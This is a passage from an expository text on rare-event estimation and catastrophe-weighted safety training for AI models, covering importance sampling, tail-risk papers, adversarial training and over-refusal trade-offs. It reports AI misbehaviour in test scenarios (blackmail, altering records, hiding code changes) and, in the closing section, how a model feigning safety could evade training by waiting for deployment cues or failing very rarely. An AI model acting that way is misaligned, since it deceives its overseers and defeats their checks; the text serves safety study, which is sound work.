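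*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) extends the margin bounds to costs that differ between examples. It applies them to a router that sends each input to one of several existing models, called experts. When one expert is the best choice for most inputs, the router can send too few inputs to the others. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, three experts covered 70%, 20% and 10% of the data. The previous method sent only 0.04% of inputs to the third expert, while the new one sent 10% and reduced the error from 34.9% to 33.7%.

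Here the costs are part of the target, and the paper proves that minimising its cost-weighted training loss also minimises the true expected cost when the class of routers is rich enough. The generalization bound requires costs between 0 and 1, and its complexity term does not depend on how the costs are distributed within that range. Rescaling larger costs to fit the range does not improve the bound, because it only changes the units. For balanced risk the largest cost is of order 1/p, so the rate is again 1/(p√n).

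## Choosing where to sample when failures are rare

In the problems so far, the source distribution Q was fixed in advance, but someone who tests a finished model can often choose it. A driving simulator can produce icy roads at night as often as the tester likes, however rare they are on real journeys. The tester draws situations from Q, called the proposal distribution, and multiplies each loss by w = P/Q as before. The bounds for a single fixed model still apply, but the tester has some control over how large the weights get.

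### The proposal with zero variance

Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on input x with its cost included, so it is never negative but can be far above 1. The variance of the weighted average over n draws is

(1/n) · (Σₓ P(x)²ℓ(x)²/Q(x) − R²),

and only the sum depends on Q. Writing R as the sum of (Pℓ/√Q) · √Q and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

R² ≤ (Σₓ P²ℓ²/Q) · (Σₓ Q) = Σₓ P²ℓ²/Q.

The two sides are equal when Pℓ/√Q is proportional to √Q, so the best proposal is

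Q*(x) = P(x) ℓ(x) / R.

Under Q*, every weighted loss equals R. The variance is zero, and a single draw gives the answer.

Nobody can use Q* exactly, because its formula contains R, the quantity the tester wants to know. If the loss is 0 or 1, Q* is P restricted to the inputs on which the model fails, so sampling from it also requires knowing where the failures are. Self-normalising does not help, because every draw from Q* is then a failure and the normalised average is 1 whatever the true risk.

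A tester can still replace ℓ(x) with an upper bound U(x) on the loss, which may be known without running the model. If Q is proportional to P · U, the weighted loss never exceeds Σₓ P(x)U(x). The range used in Hoeffding's inequality is then the average of U under P rather than its maximum.

### A failure that costs a million

Suppose dangerous situations have probability one in a million under P, a failure in one has a cost of one million, and an error anywhere else has a cost of at most 1. The tester wants an estimate of the expected cost that, with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95, is too low by no more than 0.1.

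When we sample from P, the loss has range M = 10⁶. Hoeffding's one-sided inequality requires M² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) examples, which is 10¹² × 3.0/0.02, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁴. The second moment of the loss is about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² = 10⁶, much smaller than M², so the one-sided bound that uses only the second moment requires 2 × 10⁶ × 3.0/0.01 examples, or about 6 × 10⁸.

If the tester now chooses Q in proportion to P · U, dangerous situations contribute 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1 to the total and ordinary situations contribute almost exactly 1, so each kind gets half the sample. A dangerous situation has weight 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 0.000002, which reduces the weighted loss from a failure there to 2. An ordinary situation has a weight of about 2 and a loss of at most 1.

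| Sampling plan | Largest weighted loss | Bound | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from P | 1,000,000 | Range | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| All from P | 1,000,000 | Second moment | 6 × 10⁸ |
| Half from dangerous situations | 2 | Range | 600 |

The 600 million direct draws would contain about 600 dangerous situations on average, and the sample of 600 contains about 300. Direct sampling needs so many more draws because almost all of them are ordinary situations, which provide no information about how the model behaves in dangerous ones.

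The tolerance of 0.1 is fairly loose. Because 10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ = 1, an error of 0.1 in the expected cost corresponds to an error of ten percentage points in the failure rate in dangerous situations. A tolerance of 0.001 would require 6 million examples even with the better proposal.

The calculation also assumes that the figure of one in a million is exact. If the model fails in 30% of dangerous situations and never elsewhere, the estimated expected cost will be close to 0.3. But if dangerous situations are really ten times as common, at one in 100,000, the true expected cost is 3. More testing can't reveal this error, because the tester chose the share of dangerous situations in the sample.

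To check the probability of a dangerous situation, the tester has to observe ordinary use. If none of three million situations drawn from P is dangerous, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below about one in a million. If the probability is about one in a million, estimating it to within about 10% takes around 100 million situations, of which about a hundred would be dangerous. Someone has to classify these situations, but the model doesn't have to run on them.

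The dangerous half of the sample must also represent the dangerous situations that occur under P. If the tester writes the scenarios by hand, some kinds of danger will be more common in the test than in reality, and nobody knows the weights that would correct for this.

### Rare outputs from random inputs

Nobody can list a language model's dangerous inputs in advance. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define low probability estimation as the general task of estimating how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, when the inputs come from an exactly specified distribution and the property is too rare for direct sampling to find.

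Wu and Hilton's experiments used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random sequences of Python code or Spanish words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. For the chosen tokens, this event had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which Wu and Hilton measured with 4.3 billion direct samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

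Two of the methods use importance sampling. They replace the unknown loss in P · ℓ with exp(s/T), where s scores how strongly an input favours the target token and T controls how far the proposal moves from P. One method scores each position of the input separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. It did better on the larger models.

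A third method estimates the failure rate without searching for failing inputs. It records sets of the model's activations, the internal numbers used to compute token scores, and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded sets would give about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

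Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which turned estimates of zero into positive numbers. A tester in practice couldn't fit this curve because they wouldn't have the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no input that triggered the event, so they returned zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high, especially for the rarest events.

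Their own method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight steps with probability 1/10 each. The method starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, varies the copies at random and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each step. The random variation follows a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate can be wrong if that distribution has the wrong tails. Some of the activations may also not correspond to any real input.

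The best method depended on how the score penalized underestimates and overestimates. Wu and Hilton's score penalizes an estimate by 6.7 if it is ten times too low and by 1.4 if it is ten times too high. Scores of this kind favoured the recombination method, which tends to overestimate. On a roughly symmetric score, splitting did best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for the two-layer model. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences, so the relative standard error is 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification.

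Methods that avoid searching can, in theory, estimate the probability of failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that applies SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the bits as random gives that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes this approach for catastrophic behaviour that no search can find. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

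The weak point is the assumption that the features are independent. If a single condition that occurs once in a million inputs activates all 20 features together, the true probability is at least 10⁻⁶. The Alignment Research Center also reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

Language models usually choose each token at random, so one prompt can lead to many answers. P is then the model's distribution of answers to that prompt, and the proposal is a second language model that fails more often. The probability of an answer under either model is the product of its token probabilities, so the tester can compute the weights exactly.

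Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this method to estimate how often five safety-trained models answer harmful requests. They took 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and had another model judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

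For each model under test, Angell and colleagues used a less safe version as the proposal and reweighted its answers to match the original model's distribution. Their estimates agreed with those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. In smaller tests of flattery and invented facts, the reduction in samples was largest for the rarest behaviours.

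The evidence is weaker for probabilities well below 10⁻⁴. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, only about one in ten sets of 10,000 direct samples contains a harmful answer, and such a set usually contains exactly one. The reference value is then 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high, so a correct estimate would not match it.

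Small changes in wording also greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 0.19. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer samples.

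We therefore can't infer much about use by many people from a low failure estimate for one prompt. If 99.9% of prompts have a failure probability below some level, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent prompts exceeds that level is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Forecasts of this kind worked well when tested, but the test split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared both in the data used to make the forecast and in the data used to check it.

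Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for what makes a proposal good. Let μ be the failure probability and r the share of the proposal's draws that are failures. Rescale P and Q so that each adds up to 1 over the failures alone, and let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the rescaled distributions. On the failures, P is then μ times its rescaled version and Q is r times its own, so the sum of P²/Q is μ²(1 + χ²)/r. Subtracting μ² and dividing by n gives

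variance = (μ²/n) · ((1 + χ²)/r − 1).

Direct sampling has χ² = 0 but r = μ, so for μ = 10⁻⁸ the factor in brackets is about 10⁸. A proposal that draws failures half the time reduces it to 19, even if χ² is 9. The proposal must draw failures often, with the different failures in roughly the right proportions.

Yang and colleagues train the proposal to make the event more likely, but penalize it for moving too far from the original model. Most of their test events were harmless, such as a given token appearing in a short text, and simple enough that reliable reference probabilities could be calculated separately. The table shows how many samples GPT-2 Small, an early language model, needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The single-token row is an average over ten events in 50-token texts, while each of the other rows is for a single event in 10-token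 texts.

| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Proposal samples | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
| Three tokens in order | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| Three tokens in any order | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three common tokens in any order | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 0.007× |

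In the last row, training the proposal made the estimate take about 146 times as much computation as direct sampling. Events in any order were harder because the proposal had to cover every ordering. For single tokens in 10-token texts, the estimate took 1,445 samples with the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, compared with 349 with GPT-2 Small. These savings are not comparable with the 10- to 20-fold savings that Angell and colleagues found, because their events were thousands of times more common and the number of samples required for direct sampling grows in proportion to 1/μ.

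*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that samples from the original model instead of a proposal model. The model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method groups similar partial answers, then copies those in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones. For example, if three partial answers that look likely to turn harmful have a total weight of 0.003, the method can replace them with 30 copies of weight 0.0001 each. The total weight stays the same, but the model now writes 30 continuations instead of three. The estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups.

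For a small story-writing model and a toxic continuation of probability 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the best groupings were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. They used the model's activations early in the text and a toxicity score later. Grouping by the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as direct sampling, and random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

In the same test, Angell and colleagues' method also did worse than direct sampling. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, while direct sampling with the same number of draws (14,336) would have had about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. *Beyond exponential tilting* warns that this can happen in rare-event simulation generally, where a poor proposal can even make the variance infinite.

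Liu and colleagues also tested three categories of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over five runs, their estimates were off by 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. These failures had probabilities of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, high enough that the average of five direct runs of 1,024 answers each would typically be off by only 9%, 7% and 28%. The test therefore does not show an advantage over direct sampling.

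### Failures that the proposal misses

Suppose a model fails in two ways, each with probability 10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal produces the first kind in half of its draws but the second kind only once in a billion. A sample of 1,000 then contains about 500 failures of the first kind, each with weight 2 × 10⁻⁶, and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 3%.

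The estimator is still unbiased, because about one sample in a million contains a failure of the second kind, whose weight of 1,000 raises the estimated probability to 1. The true standard deviation is therefore about 0.001, or 500 times the probability the tester wants to know, but almost no sample shows this.

Repeating the test gives nearly the same answer each time, and the effective sample size does not reveal the missing failures, just as with samples that miss region A. The average weight is also close to 1, as it should be, because the missing failures have a total probability of only one in a million under P. Yang and colleagues, who use the effective sample size to tune their proposal, point out that the observed weights cannot show that the proposal covers failures it has not produced.

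Liu and colleagues produced such an underestimate by widening the definition of failure. They first estimated the probability that a story's toxicity score exceeded a high threshold. Two proposal-based methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, came within 8% of the reference value of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues then lowered the threshold to include milder toxicity and reused the same samples. The reference value rose to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the two methods gave 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 60% too low. The versions of Liu and colleagues' own method that used activations stayed within about 2%, because the original model had written every continuation.

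One precaution is to draw each answer from the original model P with probability 1/2 and from the proposal otherwise. As with the relative density ratio, mixing in P caps the weights, in this case at 2, so the second moment of the weighted loss is at most twice that of direct sampling. This cap requires mixing over whole answers. Angell and colleagues include an option to mix the two models' probabilities at each token, which limits the weight of each token. With equal shares, that limit is 2 per token, so the limit for a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

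Mixing prevents extreme weights, but it does not make the missing failures easy to find. In the example, the second kind of failure now appears about once in two million draws, and a tester needs around six million draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

No proposal can avoid this problem if the failures could be anywhere. Because Q adds up to 1, it can exceed P in some places only by falling below it in others. If 3,000 direct draws contain no failure, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. When P is spread over many inputs, any other proposal leaves some region that holds more than 0.1% of P's probability but that 3,000 draws would still miss about 5% of the time. A proposal saves draws when the tester knows something about where failures occur, as in the example with a cost of a million, where the tester knew that expensive failures happen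 only in dangerous situations.

A failure that the judge does not recognise has a recorded loss of 0 under every proposal, so even direct sampling misses it. Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that escape detection. False alarms raise the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, the estimate for a model that never fails will converge to about 10⁻⁵.

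## Upweighting catastrophic outcomes in safety training

Someone who trains a model can also give dangerous situations more influence than their frequency would. One way is to attach a huge penalty to catastrophe and train the model to minimise expected cost. This is exactly learning with a cost-weighted loss. Suppose that dangerous situations have probability p, that a failure in one costs B, and that an error anywhere else costs at most 1. Each dangerous example then has cost weight B, and the tilting identity turns the problem into ordinary learning under a distribution in which dangerous situations have probability

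pB / (pB + 1 − p).

The normalised costs are importance weights with second moment

d_2 = (pB² + 1 − p) / (pB + 1 − p)²,

so the bounds for importance weights give the amount of data the learner needs. If p is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10 million contains about 100 dangerous situations. The table shows how much the sample is worth for different penalties.

| Penalty B | Dangerous share after tilting | d_2 | Effective sample size |
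|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 1 | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10.8 | 927,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 25,000 | 400 |
| 10 million | 99% | 98,000 | 102 |

As B grows, the effective sample size falls towards np, the number of dangerous examples in the sample. Once it is close to np, a larger penalty changes which model is best but hardly changes how much data the learner needs. The tester in the one-in-a-million example avoided this limit by choosing where to sample, and by 2016 AI safety researchers had proposed doing the same in training.

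### Searching for catastrophes before they happen

The researcher Paul Christiano described a model of learning with catastrophes. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, such as a human reviewer, can judge whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic. The agent can't consult the oracle during a real episode, and one real catastrophe counts as complete failure.

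Before each real episode, the algorithm searches all possible environments for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and searches again. With a competent learner, the number of additions is at most the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

The penalty here is only −1, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how common dangerous situations are. The search supplies examples that random sampling would almost never draw, so the learner doesn't need a large weight. But the search takes exponential time. As a practical substitute, Christiano proposes a form of adversarial training in which a second agent learns to find environments where the first one fails. The guarantee then holds only if this adversary finds every failure that matters.

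Christiano also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe in any environment. That assumption would be false if the oracle judged only outcomes, because some environments end in disaster whatever the agent does. He therefore counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible.

### A bandit that samples from its guess about the danger

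*Online Learning 2*, a forum post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, combines this approach with an explicit penalty. A learner has to choose one of K arms, each a fixed rule for responding to inputs. On input x, arm i earns a reward R(x, i) between 0 and b and causes a catastrophe with probability C(x, i). The payoff is

M = R − C/τ,

where τ is a very small risk tolerance, so 1/τ plays the part of B. During an exploration phase, catastrophes do no harm because they are simulations or proposals that a human reviews. The learner then commits to one arm, whose average payoff should be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. A standard bandit algorithm needs a number of trials of order

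K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

which again contains the square of the range.

The post's alternative draws inputs from P to measure rewards but from a proposal q̂ to measure risk. The ideal proposal for an arm is q, the distribution of inputs given that the arm causes a catastrophe. It is proportional to P · C, so it is the zero-variance proposal for estimating the arm's risk. The learner doesn't know q, but its guess has to contain a grain of truth: for some known constant a, q̂(x) is at least q(x)/a for every input and every arm. The learner multiplies each penalty by P/q̂ and clips the result at a(ε + b). The number of trials is then of order

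K(b + a(ε + b))² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

and τ has disappeared.

Clipping normally lowers the measured risk, but not for any arm the learner would choose. If an arm's overall probability of catastrophe is r, its weighted penalty on input x is (r/τ) · q(x)/q̂(x). The ratio q/q̂ averages 1 under q̂ and never exceeds a. So if r/τ were at least ε + b, the clipped penalty would average at least ε + b, and the arm's clipped payoff would be at most −ε. The learner would reject that arm, because the post assumes that one arm carries no risk, which makes the best clipped payoff at least 0. Any arm the learner accepts therefore has r/τ below ε + b, so its weighted penalty stays below a(ε + b) and clipping never changes it.

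With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = 10⁻⁶ and a = 10, the range falls from about a million to 12, and the bound on the number of trials falls by a factor of 7 billion. Much of this gain arises because the bound uses the range even though the event is rare. Taylor writes in the comments that the bound almost certainly doesn't need to depend quadratically on a, because good arms have a low average penalty. For such arms, the proposal lowers the upper bound on the second moment of the penalty from 1.1 million to 12.1, a factor of about 91,000.

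How well the method works depends on a. In the earlier example, where the proposal produces one of two equally common kinds of failure only once in a billion draws, a is 500 million and the method is worse than direct sampling. The post concedes that a guess with a grain of truth for every arm and every input may be very hard to find.

A follow-up post does without a fixed input distribution or a separate exploration phase. At each of T steps, an adversary chooses the rewards and risks after seeing how likely the learner is to pick each arm. The learner either explores, observing the result but receiving no reward, or deploys the arm without observing the result. It always explores when it estimates a high risk. Both the number of exploration steps and the regret, which is the shortfall from the best single arm, grow like T^(5/6) and don't depend on τ. For a million steps, T^(5/6) is 100,000,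 ignoring constants. This bound is loose but still keeps catastrophes rare. With τ = 10⁻²⁰, one catastrophe would outweigh a million full rewards by a factor of 10¹⁴, so the expected number of catastrophes is at most of order 10⁻¹⁴. The learner must still have risk estimates that are never too low and not far too high overall.

### Adversarial training as importance sampling

In a June 2022 LessWrong post, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a statistical reason for adversarial training, which mixes random episodes with ones in which the model might behave very badly. Training could also oversample episodes in which the model does very well, or average ones. Shlegeris argues that the loss should estimate the model's value as precisely as possible, so that each training step moves the model in a good direction. If outcomes have a heavy tail on the bad side, rare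 catastrophic actions account for much of the uncertainty about that value, so extra samples of those actions are the most useful.

Training should also oversample situations where rare, extremely good outcomes are possible, because the best proposal distribution for estimating an average is proportional to P times the absolute value of the outcome. Shlegeris gives the example of a model that could warn people about a security hole before another AI system exploits it.

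Proper importance sampling also multiplies each loss by P/Q, a step that adversarial training usually omits. The omission changes the objective in a way that the tilting identity makes precise. If oversampling raises the share of dangerous situations from p to s, training without weights minimises expected cost with the penalty

B = s(1 − p) / (p(1 − s)).

Raising a share of 1 in 100,000 to 20% implies a penalty of about 25,000. If the true share is 1 in 10 million, the same training set implies a penalty of 2.5 million. A developer who chooses s without knowing p therefore doesn't know the implied penalty. The formula also assumes that the adversary keeps the different dangers in their natural proportions. An adversary that repeats one trick gives it a far higher penalty than the rest.

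### The injury experiment of 2022

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the method on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model added one sentence to three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, and any continuation that introduced an injury counted as a failure. A small classifier scored each continuation, and the system rejected those above a threshold and sampled again.

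The baseline classifier was trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, 10% of them injurious. Ziegler and colleagues then added 1,492 snippets that contractors had written to fool the classifier, 12,514 machine paraphrases and 4,904 rewrites that contractors made with a tool that suggested word changes. They removed an equal number of ordinary snippets to keep the training set the same size. They also repeated injurious snippets up to five times, which seemed to help in a preliminary test, though the effect wasn't statistically significant.

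| | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 | 44 |

The thresholds were around 0.002. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would suit a case where missing an injury is about 500 times as bad as a false alarm. Even with such strict thresholds, contractors liked the filtered continuations about as much as the unfiltered ones. But a story can continue in many acceptable ways, and in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler expected quality to drop more on tasks that allow less freedom.

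The experiment did not establish whether adversarial training makes failures rarer in ordinary use. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Reliably showing that the rate had halved would require around 50 misses by the baseline, and therefore about 2.5 million labelled snippets instead of the 100,033 in the test. The miss rate also differs from the failure rate of the whole system. When most continuations of a prompt are injurious, the system draws many times before accepting one, and the classifier can err on each draw. Ziegler explains in the interview that the team reweighted the labelled snippets to account for this, so that they could use one set of labels for all four classifiers.

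Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". Ziegler's retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), reports that the classifier had failed to fit its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most were injurious. The team suspected that much of the gain in attack time came from the classifier recognising the style of the attacks. One member took about 40 minutes to write a plainly violent example that the classifier scored at 0.1%.

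### Whether developers can sample the danger

The bounds assume that dangerous situations appear in the training data. A model can't learn from a kind of situation that never appears there, however large the penalty. Anthropic investigated why its Claude 4 model chose blackmail in some test scenarios and attributed the behavior largely to gaps in its safety training. Later models did much better on those scenarios, but Anthropic's alignment blog then described new failures in simulated deployments, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

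Reviewers can judge invented situations, as in Christiano's model, so nobody has to wait for a real catastrophe. A model may also generalise from related situations. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary, reports that 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas improved Claude's behaviour as much as 85 million tokens that resembled the test scenarios. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds on data, because they assume that examples outside the dangerous region carry no information about behaviour inside it. But no theorem establishes how far a language model will generalise, so the reduction in data isn't guaranteed.

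Developers also don't know how often dangerous situations will arise in deployment. This may not matter for training, because a model that handles both dangerous and ordinary situations correctly has the lowest expected cost at any frequency. The frequency does matter if the available models have to trade safety against usefulness, and experiments on refusals show that they often do. Any estimate of deployment risk depends on the frequency, as in the one-in-a-million example.

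### Whether severity has a finite price

If a catastrophe is infinitely bad, every model with any chance of causing one has infinite expected cost, and the objective can't rank them. Developers can instead limit the probability of catastrophe and minimise ordinary errors within that limit. In many problems, the limit has the same effect as some finite penalty, so choosing the limit amounts to choosing B. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe is can still agree on how much data to collect, because the effective sample size is close to np for any very large B, but they will disagree about how many harmless requests the model should refuse to avoid one catastrophe.

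Irreversible harm causes a further problem when the agent learns while it is in use. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that nearly all work on sequential decisions assumes that the agent can recover from any error. Under that theory, a regret of 1,000 over a million steps is good because it averages 0.001 per step, but it is unacceptable if each unit of regret is a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up costs, and let the agent consult a mentor. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps consulting the mentor at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

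If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, the result improves, and the total regret and the rate of consultation both approach zero. The 2025 version by Plaut and colleagues also assumes that the agent can transfer knowledge between similar inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes how the agent asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before. Each question gives the agent a new example where it has the least data, which changing the penalty could not do.

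### Whether the labels are right

A large weight magnifies labelling errors. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 transcripts shows a real catastrophe, and that reviewers flag all of these but also 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven flagged transcripts are then harmless, and a huge penalty mostly teaches the model to avoid harmless behaviour. Rechecking the flagged transcripts takes little work, because there are only about eleven in every 100,000.

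Catastrophes that reviewers miss are harder to correct, since finding them means checking all the other transcripts. The objective penalises catastrophes very heavily, but only when reviewers notice them, so it favours models whose failures go unnoticed. Christiano anticipated that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human. He proposed using a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training as the judge, but upweighting catastrophes does not help build such a team.

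### Whether the model responds to weights or needs new examples

Networks that fit every training example can end up ignoring the weights, but safety fine-tuning usually stops before that point. Chen, Hao and colleagues (*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, 2026) varied the weight on harmful requests while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open model. The table gives the model's safety scores on two benchmarks and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered, averaged over five benchmarks.

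| Weight on harmful requests | Safety, JailbreakBench | Safety, STL | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| 0.75 | 91% | 93.6% | 86.9% |
| 1 | 96% | 97.9% | 85.5% |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 cut unsafe answers on STL from 12.2% to 2.1%, while needless refusals rose from 12.5% to 14.5%. The experiment didn't test weights above 1, so it doesn't show what a very large penalty would do. The trade-off can also change with the training method. Chen and colleagues trained another model at the full weight, but they changed the updates for harmless requests that look suspicious by removing the directions that dominate the updates for harmful requests. That model answered 87.4% of the harmless requests and had safety scores of 95% and 98.1%.

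Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found much weaker effects from reweighting. To change how often four language models decline unanswerable questions, they selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by each example's estimated influence, then doubled the weight of those examples or deleted them. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes the opposite of what they intended, and other weights didn't produce a regular pattern either. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had much larger and more lasting effects, and the same contrast appeared for refusals of unsafe requests. One likely reason these results differ from Chen and colleagues' is that Chen and colleagues reweighted a whole category of examples with the same lesson, while Luo and colleagues reweighted a small, mixed selection.

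Discussions of safety training often conflate reweighting examples, adding examples, and estimating risk. Raising a weight increases the influence of an example already in the training data. Only adding an example, or a new answer to an old question, gives the learner new information. Estimating risk helps developers understand a finished model but doesn't change it.

In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones when fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. Without safety examples, about 58% of attacks on the model succeeded. The table compares choosing the safety examples at random with spreading them evenly over different kinds of harm.

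| Safety examples added | Successful attacks, random choice | Successful attacks, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

The gains shrank as the number of examples grew, and the model refused more harmless requests. Going down a column increases both the number of refusal examples and the total weight on refusal. Within a row the number of examples is fixed, so the difference comes from which examples the model saw. This difference is small, and at 150 examples it is about as large as the uncertainty from the random choice. A cleaner test would compare the same 50 examples repeated twenty times with 1,000 different ones.

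*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that when refusals make up about 5% of the fine-tuning data, models often answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. That is a large effect from few examples, but a failure rate of about 5% is far too high when failures could be catastrophic.

New training examples can also reduce needless refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes these refusals to cues that a model learns from harmful requests and then finds in harmless ones. Adding harmless requests with the same cues reduced needless refusals much more than adding general instructions did. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) instead lowers the weight of harmful examples that resemble harmless ones. This may help the model answer more harmless requests, but the weight no longer represents how much harm an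 error causes, since answering a dangerous request does as much damage when the request looks innocent.

### Attackers and models that recognise a test

Expected cost depends on a fixed distribution of inputs, but attackers choose theirs after seeing how the model behaves. In the 2022 experiment, the baseline classifier missed an injury in about one of 50,000 random snippets, yet a contractor with the tool could find a failure in 13 minutes. An attacker who finds a failure can reuse it at will, so its probability under ordinary use no longer matters. Adversarial training addresses this by targeting the worst case the adversary can find. Its success depends on how well the adversary searches compared with future attackers, which a bound based on d_2 doesn't measure.

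The model may also behave differently in training and in deployment. Importance weights correct for a change in how often inputs occur, but assume that the model responds to the same input in the same way. In the interview with AXRP, Ziegler describes two ways a model that only pretends to be safe could get through training. It could wait for a clear sign that it is in deployment, or it could fail at random, so rarely that training would probably not reveal it. If it fails in one of every 10 million dangerous situations, a training set with a million of them has a 90% chance of containing no failure, while a billion in deployment would produce about a hundred. If the training set contains no failure, the loss is zero on every dangerous example, so increasing the penalty for failures has no effect.

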